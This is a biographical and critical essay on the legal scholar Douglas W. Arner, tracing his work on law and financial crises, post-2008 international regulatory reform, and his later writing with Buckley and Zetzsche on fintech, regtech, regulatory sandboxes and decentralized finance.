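# Douglas W. Arner: a career in financial law, fintech and the regulation of AI in finance

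## Education, Hong Kong and the early work on law and financial crises, to 2007

Douglas W. Arner is Kerry Holdings Professor in Law at the University of Hong Kong (HKU). He writes about how law can prevent or cause financial crises, and has advised the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the UN, among others. According to his HKU staff biography, *Prof. Douglas Arner*, he is among the fifty most downloaded authors on SSRN, where scholars post their papers.

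Finance moves money from people who currently have more than they need to people and firms who need more than they have. Banks do this by lending out deposits, and stock and bond markets do it by letting firms sell claims directly to investors. Market failures are common in both, and *Comparative Financial Regulation*, a chapter on how financial regulation differs between countries, gives these failures as the reason for regulation. The problem is clearest in banks, which promise depositors their money on demand but make loans that run for years. If enough depositors ask for cash at once, even a bank with good loans can fail. Other banks that lent to it then lose money, and their depositors panic too.

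Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads in this way and damages the financial system as a whole. Financial stability is the condition in which banks, markets and payment systems keep working under stress. Regulators pursue it by, for example, making banks hold enough capital to absorb losses. They also have other jobs, such as stopping fraud. Two newer terms are important to Arner's later career. Fintech is the use of technology to provide financial services, and also the firms that do so. Regtech is technology that firms and authorities use to comply with financial regulation or to monitor compliance.

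### Dallas, London, Hong Kong

Arner took a BA at Drury College in Missouri, where he studied literature, economics and political science. He then earned a law degree (JD) at Southern Methodist University in Dallas and a master of laws (LLM) in banking and finance at Queen Mary College in London. His PhD is from the University of London. Before the University of Hong Kong (HKU) hired him, he held a fellowship at Queen Mary's Centre for Commercial Law Studies and directed research at a small London think-tank consultancy on banking and development law, according to the publisher's biography in the Library of Congress' *Contributor biographical information*.

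Joseph J. Norton (1945–2024) was at the same law school, research centre and Hong Kong faculty as Arner. Queen Mary University of London's obituary, *Professor Joseph J Norton*, records that he practised law in Dallas from 1972, became a tenured professor at SMU in 1982, and from 1993 to 2005 was also Sir John Lubbock Professor in Banking Law at the London centre where Arner had the fellowship. In 1998 HKU created a distinguished visiting professorship to strengthen its corporate and financial law, which Norton took up. It is a fair guess that he drew Arner to Hong Kong, but the only basis for it is their overlapping posts.

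In its *History*, HKU's Asian Institute of International Financial Law (AIIFL) dates Norton's visiting post from January 1999 to June 2000, whereas the Queen Mary obituary gives 1999 to 2001. The institute's dates are safer because they match those in its earlier report on its first six years (AIIFL, 2005). Sources also disagree about when Arner arrived. Some online biographies say he joined HKU in 2000, but the institute lists him as an assistant professor in 1999–2000. The later date may come from his appointment as AIIFL's deputy director in 2000.

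In July 2002 Arner took charge of HKU's master's programme in corporate and financial law, and by 2005 he was an associate professor. In January 2006 he became director of AIIFL. He headed the Department of Law from 2011 to 2014.

### The Asian Institute of International Financial Law

AIIFL opened in July 1999, together with the master's programme. HKU's biography calls Arner a co-founder of both. The institute's own history mainly credits Norton and Say Goo, an HKU company and land lawyer, along with "other colleagues", and lists Norton and Goo as the founding directors. Goo was also the founding director of the master's programme. These accounts can both be true, since Arner was on the staff when the institute began but was a junior member of the group. "Co-founder" is accurate in that sense, though it could mislead a reader into thinking that he led the institute's creation.

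The institute brings together research by HKU's academics and hosts lectures, conferences and short professional courses. In 2005 it had nineteen fellows, who worked mainly on financial institutions and markets, trade and company law, and insolvency. The law faculty and research grants each covered part of the cost, and donors covered much of the rest. The law firm Koo and Partners and Paul Hastings, the American firm with which it became associated, gave HK$1.5 million over three years for a visiting professorship. The professional advisory board included the general counsel of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, an executive director of the Securities and Futures Commission and the head of legal and compliance at HSBC.

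These close ties gave the centre's scholars access to the people who write and apply the rules they studied. They may also have encouraged the scholars to offer advice that a regulator could use rather than ask more hostile questions, and Arner's early books do read as advice. One of the centre's visitors in November 2003 was Ross Buckley, a Paul Hastings professor then based at Bond University in Australia. He had joined AIIFL's academic advisory board the year before and would become Arner's main co-author on fintech.

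Arner has directed the institute twice and no longer does.

| Director | Term |
|---|---|
| Joseph J. Norton and Say Goo | 1999–2000 |
| Charles Booth | December 2000 – December 2005 |
| Douglas Arner | January 2006 – June 2011 |
| Say Goo | July 2011 – June 2015 |
| Gary Meggitt | July 2015 – June 2019 |
| Douglas Arner | July 2019 – June 2021 |
| Emily Lee | from July 2021 |
| Giuliano Castellano | current; first full year 2025–26 |

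Norton stayed on AIIFL's academic advisory board until June 2024, the month he died (AIIFL, *Academic Advisory Board*). AIIFL's *Annual Report* (2026) lists Arner among the fellows and counts thirty events between July 2025 and June 2026, including a conference with the UN's trade law commission on secured lending law. AIIFL now covers fintech, digital assets and AI in finance as well as its older subjects.

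### The crises of the 1990s and the first books

When AIIFL opened, East Asia was still recovering from a financial crisis. Thailand had given up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997. Banks and companies there had taken on heavy short-term dollar debts, which grew beyond what they could pay when the currency fell. Investors then reassessed other countries with similar debts, and the panic spread to Indonesia and South Korea. Mexico had gone through a similar crisis in 1994 and 1995.

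In May 1998 Michel Camdessus, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), announced that world leaders wanted to design a new financial "architecture", a term then used throughout the debate. According to the chapter *Architects of stability*, Camdessus wanted it to rest on openness to foreign finance, good governance and more economic transparency. Much of this is work for lawyers, because a government that promises transparency needs accounting rules, disclosure duties and somebody with the power to enforce them.

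Arner's first two books, both co-edited, came out of this period. *Financial Crises in the 1990s: A Global Perspective* was published in 2001 by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, and *International Financial Sector Reform: Standard Setting and Infrastructure Development* followed in 2002. The second title shifts the focus from crises to reform, and its term "infrastructure" is also central to his 2007 book. By 2005 Arner had also joined teams working on financial reform projects in China, South Korea, Indonesia, Thailand and three African countries, and, with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, in Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

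Arner went on to co-edit and co-write more books. A guide to the structure of regulatory agencies came out in 2003, followed in 2006 by books on financial reform in China after it joined the World Trade Organization, on Asia's bond markets and on Hong Kong's financial markets. A book on project finance came out in 2007, as did the only book he wrote alone in this period.

### *Financial Stability, Economic Growth, and the Role of Law*

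In *Financial Stability, Economic Growth, and the Role of Law*, Arner (2007) asked how a country can prevent financial crises and still develop a financial system that helps it grow. These aims can conflict. A government could avoid most banking crises by allowing very little banking, but that would slow economic growth.

In the opening chapter, *Law, Finance and Development* (2007), Arner argues that law, legal institutions and regulatory systems, which he calls "legal infrastructure", are fundamental to financial stability and the development of finance, both of which he considers essential to economic growth. He presents this as a view that economists had only recently accepted. Until the mid-1990s, he writes, work on economic development largely ignored the financial sector, and most economists had also ignored law.

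Arner (2007), in *Preconditions for and Institutional Underpinnings of Finance*, argues that a country first needs property rights and enforceable contracts, because a market economy cannot exist without them. It also needs people trained to run a financial system. In his account, the country then needs laws that let owners use their property to raise money, for example through collateral or leasing, as well as company law and a supportive fiscal system.

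A farm loan illustrates the reason for the order. A bank will lend against the farm if the law settles who owns it and a court will let the bank sell it after a default. Even a good collateral law is of little use where nobody can prove title to land.

Arner (2007) next covers central banking and financial infrastructure, then bank regulation, and then securities markets, insurance, pensions and microfinance. In the chapter *Banking* (2007), he makes a historical case for attending to banks. He counts weak institutions and poor supervision among the significant causes of the developing-country debt crisis and the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the collapses of the banks BCCI and Barings, and the Mexican and Asian crises. Several of these crises and collapses happened in rich countries with old legal systems, which fits a little awkwardly with the book's focus on advice for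 mostly poorer countries.

Liberalization comes late in the book, and the order of reforms matters most there. A government liberalizes by lifting controls, for example by letting banks set their own interest rates, borrow abroad or face foreign competitors. In *Financial Liberalization, Financial Conglomerates and Financial Regulatory Structure*, Arner (2007) accepts that this supports growth. But a government that liberalizes before building the legal and regulatory framework can raise the risk of a crisis. Banks newly allowed to borrow in dollars need supervisors who can see how much they have borrowed and stop them. His rule for all such choices is to deal with threats to stability first while still supporting development and innovation.

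Countries can draw on international standards for the content of these laws. After the crises of the 1990s, international bodies wrote or revised codes on matters such as bank supervision, and in 1999 governments created the Financial Stability Forum, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators met to coordinate. In *Law, Financial Stability and the International Financial Architecture* (2007), Arner judges that these standards and the Forum were the only parts of the much-discussed "new architecture" that were new. He stresses that a standard has no effect until a country puts it into its own law and applies it, so he also discusses how international bodies monitor and support that domestic work.

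Arner also criticises the standards for focusing on stability and neglecting development. In *The International Financial Architecture* (2007), he argues that both the codes and the monitoring should cover the two together, for the benefit of developing countries and those moving away from central planning. The final chapter, *Reforming Financial Systems* (2007), calls the standards a very useful starting point but leaves the main decisions to individual countries. Arner advises each government to choose institutions that suit its level of development and to plan its legal and financial framework as a whole. He suggests that countries wanting to build finance regionally draw on the European Union's experience.

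The book seems to have attracted few published reviews, if any, so there is little criticism from the time to help judge its claims. It is mostly a synthesis of economists' findings and the standards that officials were writing, which Arner used to set out what governments should do and in what order. The advice on sequencing is the most useful part, because a finance ministry can act on it and the Asian crisis had just shown the harm of ignoring it.

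The first step in the argument, that law leads to growth, is harder to establish. Rich countries have good courts and large banking systems, but growth may be as much a cause of good courts as a result of them. China is the difficult case because its economy had grown very fast for decades before it passed a general property law in 2007, and state-owned banks dominated its finance throughout. Arner could reply that his claim about property rights concerns market-based financial systems, and that China's was not one. That reply works, but he would have to accept that a country can grow quickly for a long time without the foundations he puts first.

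Later research also complicates the link from finance to growth. The IMF's *How Much Finance Is Too Much* (2015), which used an index of financial development for over 170 countries, found that past a certain point the benefit to growth begins to decline while economic and financial volatility rises. These findings are fairly consistent with Arner's insistence on pairing development with stability. They also fit his emphasis on law, since the IMF found that strong institutions and sound supervision improve the trade-off. But they count against any reading of the book in which more finance is always better.

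HKU gave Arner its Outstanding Young Researcher Award in 2007. He was then an associate professor and director of AIIFL, had written more than forty studies, articles and chapters, and had worked on financial reform in over twenty economies.

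## The 2008 crisis and the reform of international financial regulation, 2008 to 2016

In the years before 2008, American lenders made many mortgages that borrowers could not repay, and banks packaged these loans into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, the securities lost value and nobody could tell which firms would bear the losses. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and panic spread through the financial system. Arner's 2007 book had mostly advised countries that were still building their financial systems, but this crisis, the worst since the Great Depression, started in the United States.

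### What Arner thought had failed

Arner (2011), in *Adaptation and Resilience in Global Financial Regulation*, listed seven things a country needs to contain systemic risk. Four help prevent crises: reliable payment and settlement systems, well-managed firms, disclosure, and safety rules such as minimum capital. The other three limit the damage: a lender of last resort (usually a central bank that lends to firms short of cash), a way to close or restructure failing firms, and protection for their customers. Arner took the list from his 2007 book and found weaknesses in every item.

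One example is derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. Before 2008, firms mostly traded them privately with each other, so neither regulators nor other traders could see who would owe what to whom if a large firm failed. Much of the other risk built up at mortgage brokers and in entities that banks kept off their balance sheets. Firms had often moved business there because the rules were weaker, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Regulators also focused on the safety of each firm and neglected the links between firms.

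Arner mostly blamed national authorities for the crisis. With Michael Taylor, a former head of banking policy at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, he wrote that poor international coordination was "by no means at the heart" of it. In *The Global Financial Crisis and the Financial Stability Board*, Arner and Taylor (2009) pointed to American failures, such as the Federal Reserve's delay until 2008 in using its powers over mortgage lending. Yet in their conclusion they listed the lack of arrangements for failing global firms among the major causes of the crisis's "systemic phase". The two claims are consistent if the first is about how the losses built up and the second is about how they turned into a worldwide panic.

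### Why a cross-border bank defeats national regulators

A London bank's branch in Hong Kong is not a separate company, so its depositors have a claim on the bank in London. British officials answer to British taxpayers, so if the bank gets into trouble, they have good reason to keep its cash at home. Hong Kong officials know this and have good reason to seize whatever the branch still holds. Each side is protecting its own public, but their competition for assets can destroy value that an orderly closure would have saved.

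Arner and Taylor use a saying common among regulators, that banks are international in life but national in death. Bankruptcy courts are national, and so are the central banks and treasuries that pay for rescues.

Arner and Norton, in *Building a Framework to Address Failure of Complex Global Financial Institutions* (2009), trace the problem to the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). It had a Luxembourg charter, a treasury operation in the Cayman Islands, its main operating base in London and offices in over seventy countries. No regulator or auditor could see all of it. Regulators found fraud at its core and closed it in 1991, and creditors waited years for their money. Because BCCI was not large enough to bring down other banks, governments could put off deciding how to deal with a bank that was large enough to do so.

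Lehman had more than $600 billion of debt when it failed. Its bankruptcy led to proceedings in New York, London, Hong Kong, Tokyo and elsewhere. According to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, American officials had thought the bankruptcy courts could handle Lehman and realised within a day that they were wrong. The insurer AIG, which operated in over a hundred countries under hundreds of regulators, was also near collapse. The US government decided that AIG was too entangled with other firms to be allowed to fail, and by spring 2009 the company had received over $150 billion in public support.

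Arner and Taylor expected voluntary agreements to share such costs to fail, because each government would look after itself once a bank was collapsing. They also rejected a global regulator, because national taxpayers pay for rescues and politicians will not give up control over banks that may need them. Instead they suggested using binding arbitration to decide who pays, perhaps modelled on the World Trade Organization's system for settling trade disputes. They admitted that governments had shown no will to create it.

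Arner and Norton therefore recommended that a country require each foreign bank to operate through a local subsidiary, a separate company with its own capital that local regulators supervise and local courts can wind up. A country can adopt this rule alone. In the example above, Hong Kong's depositors would then have a claim on a Hong Kong company with its own money. But a bank whose capital is held in subsidiaries in thirty countries cannot easily move it to the one where losses appear. If every country adopted the rule, global banking would become safer for each host country but more fragmented and probably more expensive. Arner recommended it in 2011 as the only available way to limit local damage.

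### *From Crisis to Crisis*

Ross Buckley, who had visited AIIFL in 2003, wrote a working paper with Arner in 2009 on redesigning the international economic system. Their first book together, *From Crisis to Crisis* (Buckley and Arner 2011), is more critical of global finance than anything Arner had written before. They argue that the system rests on capital account liberalization, the removal of barriers to moving money between countries, and that the system has served lenders and borrowers badly.

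Buckley and Arner open with a history of the global financial system, then cover the Latin American and African debt crisis of 1982 and the Brady Plan, under which debtor countries exchanged bank loans for bonds. They then discuss the Asian crisis of 1997, Argentina's collapse in 2001, the history of debt relief and the crisis of 2008. According to the abstract of the opening chapter, *History of the Global Financial System*, the system has been increasingly unstable since the early 1980s. In 2008 its weaknesses brought rich countries close to bankruptcy and caused terrible suffering among the poorest people in poor countries. Buckley and Arner complain that officials responded with little fresh thinking.

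In 2007 Arner accepted that liberalization helps growth if a country first builds the laws and supervision to cope with it. The 2011 book treats free movement of capital as a cause of financial crises. That explanation fits Thailand, with its dollar debts in 1997, better than the United States, which borrows in its own currency and whose crisis began with bad mortgages at home. Foreign money helped to finance those mortgages, but Arner and Taylor blamed weak American regulation in their article.

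The last chapters discuss remedies, including separate measures for developing countries and two kinds of global measure, levies on banks and changes to "national balance sheets". A national balance sheet is the mix of what a country owns and owes. For a country like Thailand in 1997, a safer mix would have contained more long-term debt in its own currency. The global proposals seem to be more Buckley's than Arner's. According to the bookseller Powell's, an earlier book by Buckley had already dealt with the national balance sheet problem and proposed global tax and bankruptcy regimes. Arner, writing with Taylor, had been more cautious about what governments would accept. Events supported his caution, since the G20 never agreed on a common bank levy, though Britain and some other countries introduced their own.

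### What the G20 and the Financial Stability Board adopted

The leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, first met in November 2008, after the G7 group of rich countries had decided that it could not manage the response alone. Buckley (2014), in *The G20's Performance in Global Financial Regulation*, called this one of the most important decisions of the century. In April 2009 the G20 leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members and a mandate to coordinate reform and monitor whether countries carried it out. Members promised to apply international standards and accept peer reviews, but the FSB is not based on a treaty and cannot force them to comply.

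Arner and Taylor thought this could work reasonably well for prevention. They suggested that the FSB copy securities regulators, who vet applicants before admitting them to their information-sharing agreement and can expel members who break its terms.

In 2011 Arner concluded that the reforms would not have prevented the 2008 crisis if they had been in place before it.

| Problem | Agreed by early 2011 | Arner's assessment |
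|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Basel III, with higher requirements for shareholders' money | Important progress, but probably too little for another 2008 |
| Excessive borrowing | A simple limit, still on trial | Without it the reforms fail his test |
| Private derivatives | Central clearing of standard contracts by the end of 2012 | Might prove sufficient, but markets had hardly changed |
| Very large firms | Fifty-one recommendations | Would have gone a long way towards preventing the crisis |
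| Risk across the whole system | A commitment to monitor it | Little agreement on how |
| Failure of cross-border firms | Principles for cooperation | Still up to national authorities |

Basel III, the new international standard for bank capital, shows why Arner cared so much about borrowing. It requires common equity, which is mainly shareholders' money, equal to 4.5% of a bank's assets after they are weighted by risk, plus a buffer of 2.5%. If a bank holds $100 of mortgage securities with a weight of 20%, it counts them as $20 and needs only $1.40 of equity. Banks had become very good at finding assets whose weights were too low for their risk. A leverage ratio is much harder to game because it ignores the weights and compares capital with the full $100.

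Arner's test was fair, since leaders were already announcing a framework to "transform the global financial system", but he applied it early, and reform continued. In November 2014 the FSB set out rules for the world's thirty most important banks, which Financier Worldwide's *FSB outlines new rules on 'too big to fail'* (2015) describes. These banks would need enough capital and suitable debt to absorb losses equal to as much as a quarter of their risk-weighted assets. Investors would then pay for a failure before taxpayers did, which reduces the bill governments have to divide but does not oblige them to cooperate. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS with Swiss public support instead of using the resolution plan they had prepared with foreign regulators, which is close to what Arner and Taylor would have predicted.

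The political scientist Daniel Drezner takes a much more favorable view of the same institutions, arguing that global economic governance helped the world avoid a second Great Depression. A reviewer in the Boston Review objected that the economic ideas Drezner credits with guiding governments through the crisis had also helped to cause it. Drezner and Arner are largely answering different questions. Central banks and governments did contain the panic, but Arner could still be right that their new rules would not have prevented it.

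Other critics thought the reformers were doing too much. In a Lowy Institute publication on the G20, Steven Bardy warned that the FSB might stray beyond its role and that G20 leaders approved its work uncritically. He wanted regulators to compare costs and benefits before each new initiative and to consider the combined effect of all the reforms. Arner's 2011 article is weak on this point. It notes that higher capital requirements restrict lending but does not work out how much lending is worth giving up for more safety. In the same publication as Bardy, Buckley thought that the G20 and FSB had responded quite well to the crisis but adapted less well to deeper changes in the world.

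### *Reconceptualising Global Finance and its Regulation*

In December 2013 AIIFL held a conference with the University of Edinburgh and the University of New South Wales. Arner, Buckley and Emilios Avgouleas edited the resulting book, which came out in 2016. According to AIIFL's *Reconceptualising Global Finance and its Regulation*, the book starts from the view that the financial system might not survive another global crisis. HKU Law's *New Book* (2016) reports that the editors propose to start by understanding how markets, laws and regulatory initiatives interact across the world.

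This collection has many writers, so it has no single programme of reform as the 2011 book does. Rolf Weber, for instance, writes on banks' duty to check whether their business harms human rights, and William Blair writes on the role of standards. Dirk Zetzsche, who soon joined Arner and Buckley in their work on fintech, asks how financial centres can compete when access to foreign markets depends on having equivalent rules.

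Reviewing *Reconceptualising Global Finance and its Regulation* in the *Banking and Finance Law Review*, Hossein Nabilou found the book most valuable for explaining recent rules and institutions, according to an excerpt quoted by the bookseller Better Read. That praises the book more as a guide to the new system than as the fundamental rethinking its title implies.

### Western rules in Asian markets

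Arner continued to publish on Asia, where he worked. He co-wrote *Finance in Asia*, which appeared in 2013 along with a four-volume collection of major writings on the subject. A second edition of *Financial Markets in Hong Kong*, on the city's financial law and practice, came out in 2016.

Arner had long supported international standards, but he did not think that Asian governments should copy American or British institutions. In his 2011 article he wrote that no single regulatory structure had proved best, and that each country's structure should suit its history, culture, legal system and level of financial development. Arner and Taylor noted that the standards of the 1990s were meant for every country, including those that had no part in writing them. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee expanded to include China, India, Indonesia and South Korea.

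The same rule can work differently between countries, partly because of who owns the banks. Western reformers wanted to make it possible for large banks to fail, so that investors would watch them more carefully. In many countries, a few banks dominate the market and have close ties to the state, and people expect the government to save them. Arner advised such governments to admit this and strictly limit the risks the banks may take.

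Timing was another difficulty. In 2010, higher capital requirements could hold back recovery in America, Europe and Japan, where growth was weak, but help to cool lending in the parts of Asia that risked overheating.

This advice is sensible, but officials in a finance ministry can't tell from the word "culture" which parts of Basel III to change, and a well-connected bank can use the same argument to ask for an exemption. Arner's more specific proposals are easier to use. For example, the subsidiary requirement suits a place like Hong Kong, where many foreign banks operate.

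### Posts and advisory work

Arner was an associate professor in 2009 and a full professor by 2011, when he became head of HKU's Department of Law for three years. From 2005 to 2016 he helped run the Asia-America Institute in Transnational Law, a joint venture with Duke University. HKU's biography lists him as the institute's director, but the International Insolvency Institute's *Professor Douglas W. Arner* and his own articles from 2009 list him as co-director.

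From 2012 to 2018 he coordinated "Enhancing Hong Kong's Future as a Leading International Financial Centre", a large project funded by Hong Kong's Research Grants Council. He was also a founding member of the Financial Services Development Council, which advises the Hong Kong government on developing the industry, and served until 2019. These roles put him close to people with a stake in Hong Kong's success as a financial centre while he was writing about how to regulate its financial sector.

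Arner's biographies differ on his role at the Australian Centre for International Finance and Regulation and on its dates. HKU's biography lists him as a member of the centre's international advisory board from 2010 to 2016, while the Asia Global Institute's *Douglas Arner* lists him as a board member from 2012 to 2016. Buckley held a professorship whose title included the centre's name.

Arner has also consulted for the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the IMF, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), among others. He and Norton took part for several years in the World Bank and IMF's Global Bank Insolvency Initiative, which published an overview of the law and institutions for dealing with failed banks in April 2009. The overview covers the official administration, restructuring and liquidation of banks, and how to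 apply these in a systemic crisis. Arner and Norton wanted the initiative to cover other financial firms as well, such as Lehman and AIG.

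## The turn to fintech and the partnership with Buckley and Zetzsche, 2015 to 2024

Arner's interest in technology grew out of his work on crises. Governments had aimed most new rules at banks, but by 2015 other companies were moving and lending large sums. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba, for example, offered its customers a money market fund called Yu'e Bao, which paid interest and let them withdraw cash at any time. Within nine months it was the fourth-largest money market fund in the world, and savers could run on it much as they run on a bank.

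Arner began writing on fintech with Janos Barberis, a researcher at AIIFL who had founded an organisation called FinTech HK. They warned that a fintech firm could go from "too small to care" to "too big to fail" before regulators had contacted it. Ross Buckley joined them for a longer paper in October 2015. Part of the funding came from Arner's project on Hong Kong's future as a financial centre, so he was again studying an industry that the city hoped to attract.

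### Buckley and Zetzsche

Buckley is a Scientia Professor, a senior research post, at UNSW Sydney. He practised law in Hong Kong and New York before he became an academic. He later worked with the UN Capital Development Fund on mobile phone banking in developing countries, which gave the group knowledge of fintech there. He has chaired the digital finance advisory panel of Australia's securities regulator since 2017, and in 2023 he joined the board that sets the country's payments policy.

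Dirk Zetzsche holds the ADA Chair in Financial Law at the University of Luxembourg, which focuses on inclusive finance, or financial services for people whom banks neglect. He mainly contributed his knowledge of European Union law. The EU has written detailed rules on crypto and financial data, which other countries often study when drafting their own. Arner brought his work on financial stability and his experience of reform in Asia.

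The three worked with regulators in 62 countries between 2015 and 2025. This gave them evidence that few law professors have, but it also means they sometimes assess policies they helped shape.

### The periods of fintech

In *The Evolution of FinTech*, Arner, Barberis and Buckley argued that fintech was much older than the word. Finance had depended on new technology since at least 1866, when the first successful transatlantic cable let traders in London and New York exchange prices quickly. The paper appeared in the Georgetown Journal of International Law in 2016 and has over 3,500 citations on Google Scholar.

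| Period | Dates | Who led | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinTech 1.0 | 1866–1967 | Builders of infrastructure | Telegraph, telephone |
| FinTech 2.0 | 1968–2008 | Banks | Cash machines, electronic payments, online banking |
| FinTech 3.0 | 2009–2019 | Start-ups, in rich countries | Online lending between individuals |
| FinTech 3.5 | From 2007 | Telephone and internet companies, in developing countries | Mobile money |
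| FinTech 4.0 | From 2020 | Large platforms | Big data, AI, digital identity |

Arner gives these dates for the periods in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a set of lecture slides. The 2015 draft ended the first period in 1987, the year of a worldwide stock market crash that many people blamed on computerised trading. The later version ends it in 1967, when Barclays installed the first cash machine. Moving the boundary by twenty years did not change the argument, so the periods are best read as a way of organising the history.

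The paper's argument is about who provides financial services. Regulators in the second period assumed that any firm offering online banking would be a licensed bank with a compliance department. In the paper's account, the 2008 crisis ended that assumption in several ways. People lost trust in banks. In a 2015 survey, 37% of Americans said they trusted Citibank, against 71% for Amazon and 64% for Google. Higher capital requirements made small loans less attractive to banks, so some borrowers looked elsewhere. The crisis also put many finance professionals out of work, some of whom took their skills to start-ups. In 2012 the US Congress made it easier for young companies to raise money online, partly to create jobs.

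This is plausible, but the crisis probably explains less than the paper implies. The online lender Zopa opened in Britain in 2005, and the iPhone went on sale in 2007. Cheap computing would have brought new firms into finance anyway, though stricter rules for banks gave those firms an advantage.

Arner and colleagues limit the explanation to rich countries. They argue that fintech grew in Asia and Africa because many people there had never had a useful bank. At most a fifth of African households had access to formal or semi-formal financial services. In Kenya, the telephone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people buy electronic money from a shopkeeper and send it by text message. In under five years, payments through M-Pesa exceeded 43% of Kenya's GDP. Other countries found M-Pesa hard to copy, and some mobile money companies put a warning on their staff's screens that they were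 not in Kenya.

Arner later added FinTech 4.0, which centres on platforms. A payment app becomes more useful as more people join it, and each payment gives the company data that it can use to sell loans or insurance. Large financial firms already have an advantage because they can spread their costs. Together, these effects can leave two or three giants in control of a market that start-ups had opened. Arner therefore treats platforms as a problem for competition and data law as well as for financial regulation.

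### Regtech

Western banks had paid over $242 billion in fines since 2008, according to *The Evolution of FinTech*, so they had a strong reason to buy software that made compliance cheaper. Arner, Barberis and Buckley thought this software, known as regtech, could also let supervisors read a bank's data directly and follow its condition almost continuously. Banks normally calculate their capital and cash at set dates and report them to their supervisor. By the time the numbers arrive, they are old and the bank has had time to make them look good.

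They also suggested that a new firm might give its regulator more data in exchange for a lower capital requirement, which would rise as the firm grew. In a later article, posted by HKU Law (2017), they predicted that regtech would lead to a "reconceptualization of the nature of financial regulation". Arner, Barberis and Buckley then edited *The RegTech Book* (2019), a handbook for investors, entrepreneurs and regulators.

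Better data would have helped regulators see the risks in derivatives before 2008. But software helps little when a regulator is slow to act, as the Federal Reserve was on mortgage lending. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

### A start-up meets its regulator

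In his slides, Arner lists the ways a regulator can respond to something new: do nothing, show leniency, run a structured experiment such as a sandbox, or design new rules. If a Hong Kong start-up let domestic workers send money home by phone, for example, the regulator could respond in any of these ways.

At first the company has 300 customers and the regulator does nothing. That inaction lets the founders trade freely if no law covers the service, but it keeps them out of business if the law treats holding customers' money as banking. In 2015 even the smallest Hong Kong bank needed at least HK$300 million in capital, while Britain let some small specialist banks start with £1.2 million.

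*The Evolution of FinTech* makes a good case for regulators to be patient at this stage. Many new products fail, and a regulator that studies all of them has less time for the large firms that could cause a crisis. American banks introduced online banking in 1980 and abandoned it in 1983, so detailed rules for it would have been wasted effort.

The start-up now has 3,000 customers and asks for permission to continue. The regulator replies that it will take no action as long as the firm keeps customers' money in a separate bank account. This approach is quick and suits a case legislators never imagined. However, competitors may not know what the regulator agreed to, and the next applicant may get a different answer.

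In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator grants such permission under published entry conditions. The start-up can test its service for, say, six months with up to 5,000 customers and a limit on each transfer. If the software sends money to the wrong person, the losses are small and the regulator sees what went wrong.

After the test, the firm needs a lasting legal basis. The regulator could create a licence for payment companies that requires less capital than a bank needs but sets strict rules on protecting customers' money. India did something similar with its licence for payments banks. If two million people later keep their savings in the app, its failure could leave whole neighbourhoods unable to pay for food, so the firm's duties should then be closer to a bank's.

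Arner calls this a graduated, proportional, risk-based approach, in which the rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. It is the most useful idea in this part of his work, because it gives small firms lighter rules without promising that those rules will last. It is also harder to apply than it sounds. Size is only a rough guide to danger, and *The Evolution of FinTech* notes that the 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets showed that smaller traders can also threaten the system. A firm just below a threshold may split itself in two to avoid the stricter rules. Regulators also need to notice in time when a firm becomes important, so the approach depends heavily on regtech.

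China's online lending industry shows what can happen when regulators are late to notice a new business. *The Evolution of FinTech* reported that over 2,000 lending platforms were operating there without clear rules, and a Chinese rating agency had already flagged more than 1,250 as risky. Many failed or turned out to be frauds, and by the end of 2020 the authorities had closed the whole industry. The paper identified several of the dangers, including possible Ponzi schemes, but advised against regulating too early. Arner and colleagues kept that advice in the abstract when they revised it in 2019.

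### The case against sandboxes

Britain opened its sandbox in 2016 and dozens of countries followed. Critics objected that a sandbox helps only the few firms it admits, and that customers may think admission means the regulator has approved the product. A regulator that has spent months helping a firm may also find it awkward to punish that firm later. Countries that compete for fintech business can be tempted to relax protections more than a test requires.

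Some of the strongest criticism of regulatory sandboxes came from Arner's own group. In *Building FinTech Ecosystems* (2020), Buckley, Arner, Robin Veidt and Zetzsche argued that most of the benefits credited to sandboxes come from innovation hubs, where firms can ask a regulator which rules apply to them. A hub costs less, can help many more firms and does not require suspending any rules. They advised regulators to build a good hub first and add a sandbox only where it is useful. This is a sensible correction to their earlier papers, which had enthusiastically presented sandboxes as an important part of a new framework. The four returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation Hubs*.

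Defenders of sandboxes can reply that advice is not enough when the law forbids a product, since an innovation hub can only tell the firm that the product is illegal. Investors also seem to value admission to a sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that firms entering the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not entered. This finding does not show whether the firms' customers were better off.

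### Can software replace financial law?

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of financial services that run as software on blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly. A program called a smart contract does the work of a bank or broker. For example, a borrower might deposit $150 of one cryptocurrency and receive a loan of $100 in another without a loan officer's approval. If the price of the deposit falls too far, the program sells it to repay the lender, without needing a court to enforce the contract.

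This directly challenges Arner's view in his 2007 book that finance depends on property rights, courts and supervisors. In "Decentralized Finance" (2020), Zetzsche, Arner and Buckley replied that when designers remove control from one part of a financial service, it tends to gather in a less visible part. They wanted regulators to find and supervise that part, and they proposed "embedded regulation", which means writing legal requirements into the software. In the lending example, the code could block loans above a legal limit and let a supervisor watch the total in real time. Bermuda's financial regulator is now testing this kind of supervision with a few crypto firms.

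In *From Centralized to Decentralized Finance*, Zetzsche and Anker-Sørensen (2022) call services "fake DeFi" if they claim to have no one in charge when somebody is. A crash that year showed how much of the crypto market depended on ordinary companies, such as the exchange FTX and the lender Celsius, which both held customers' assets and went bankrupt. In *Centralization in Decentralized Finance*, Arner, Ratna and colleagues (2025) argue that crypto markets have developed much the same intermediaries and infrastructure as traditional finance, and they expect crypto to become a regulated industry.

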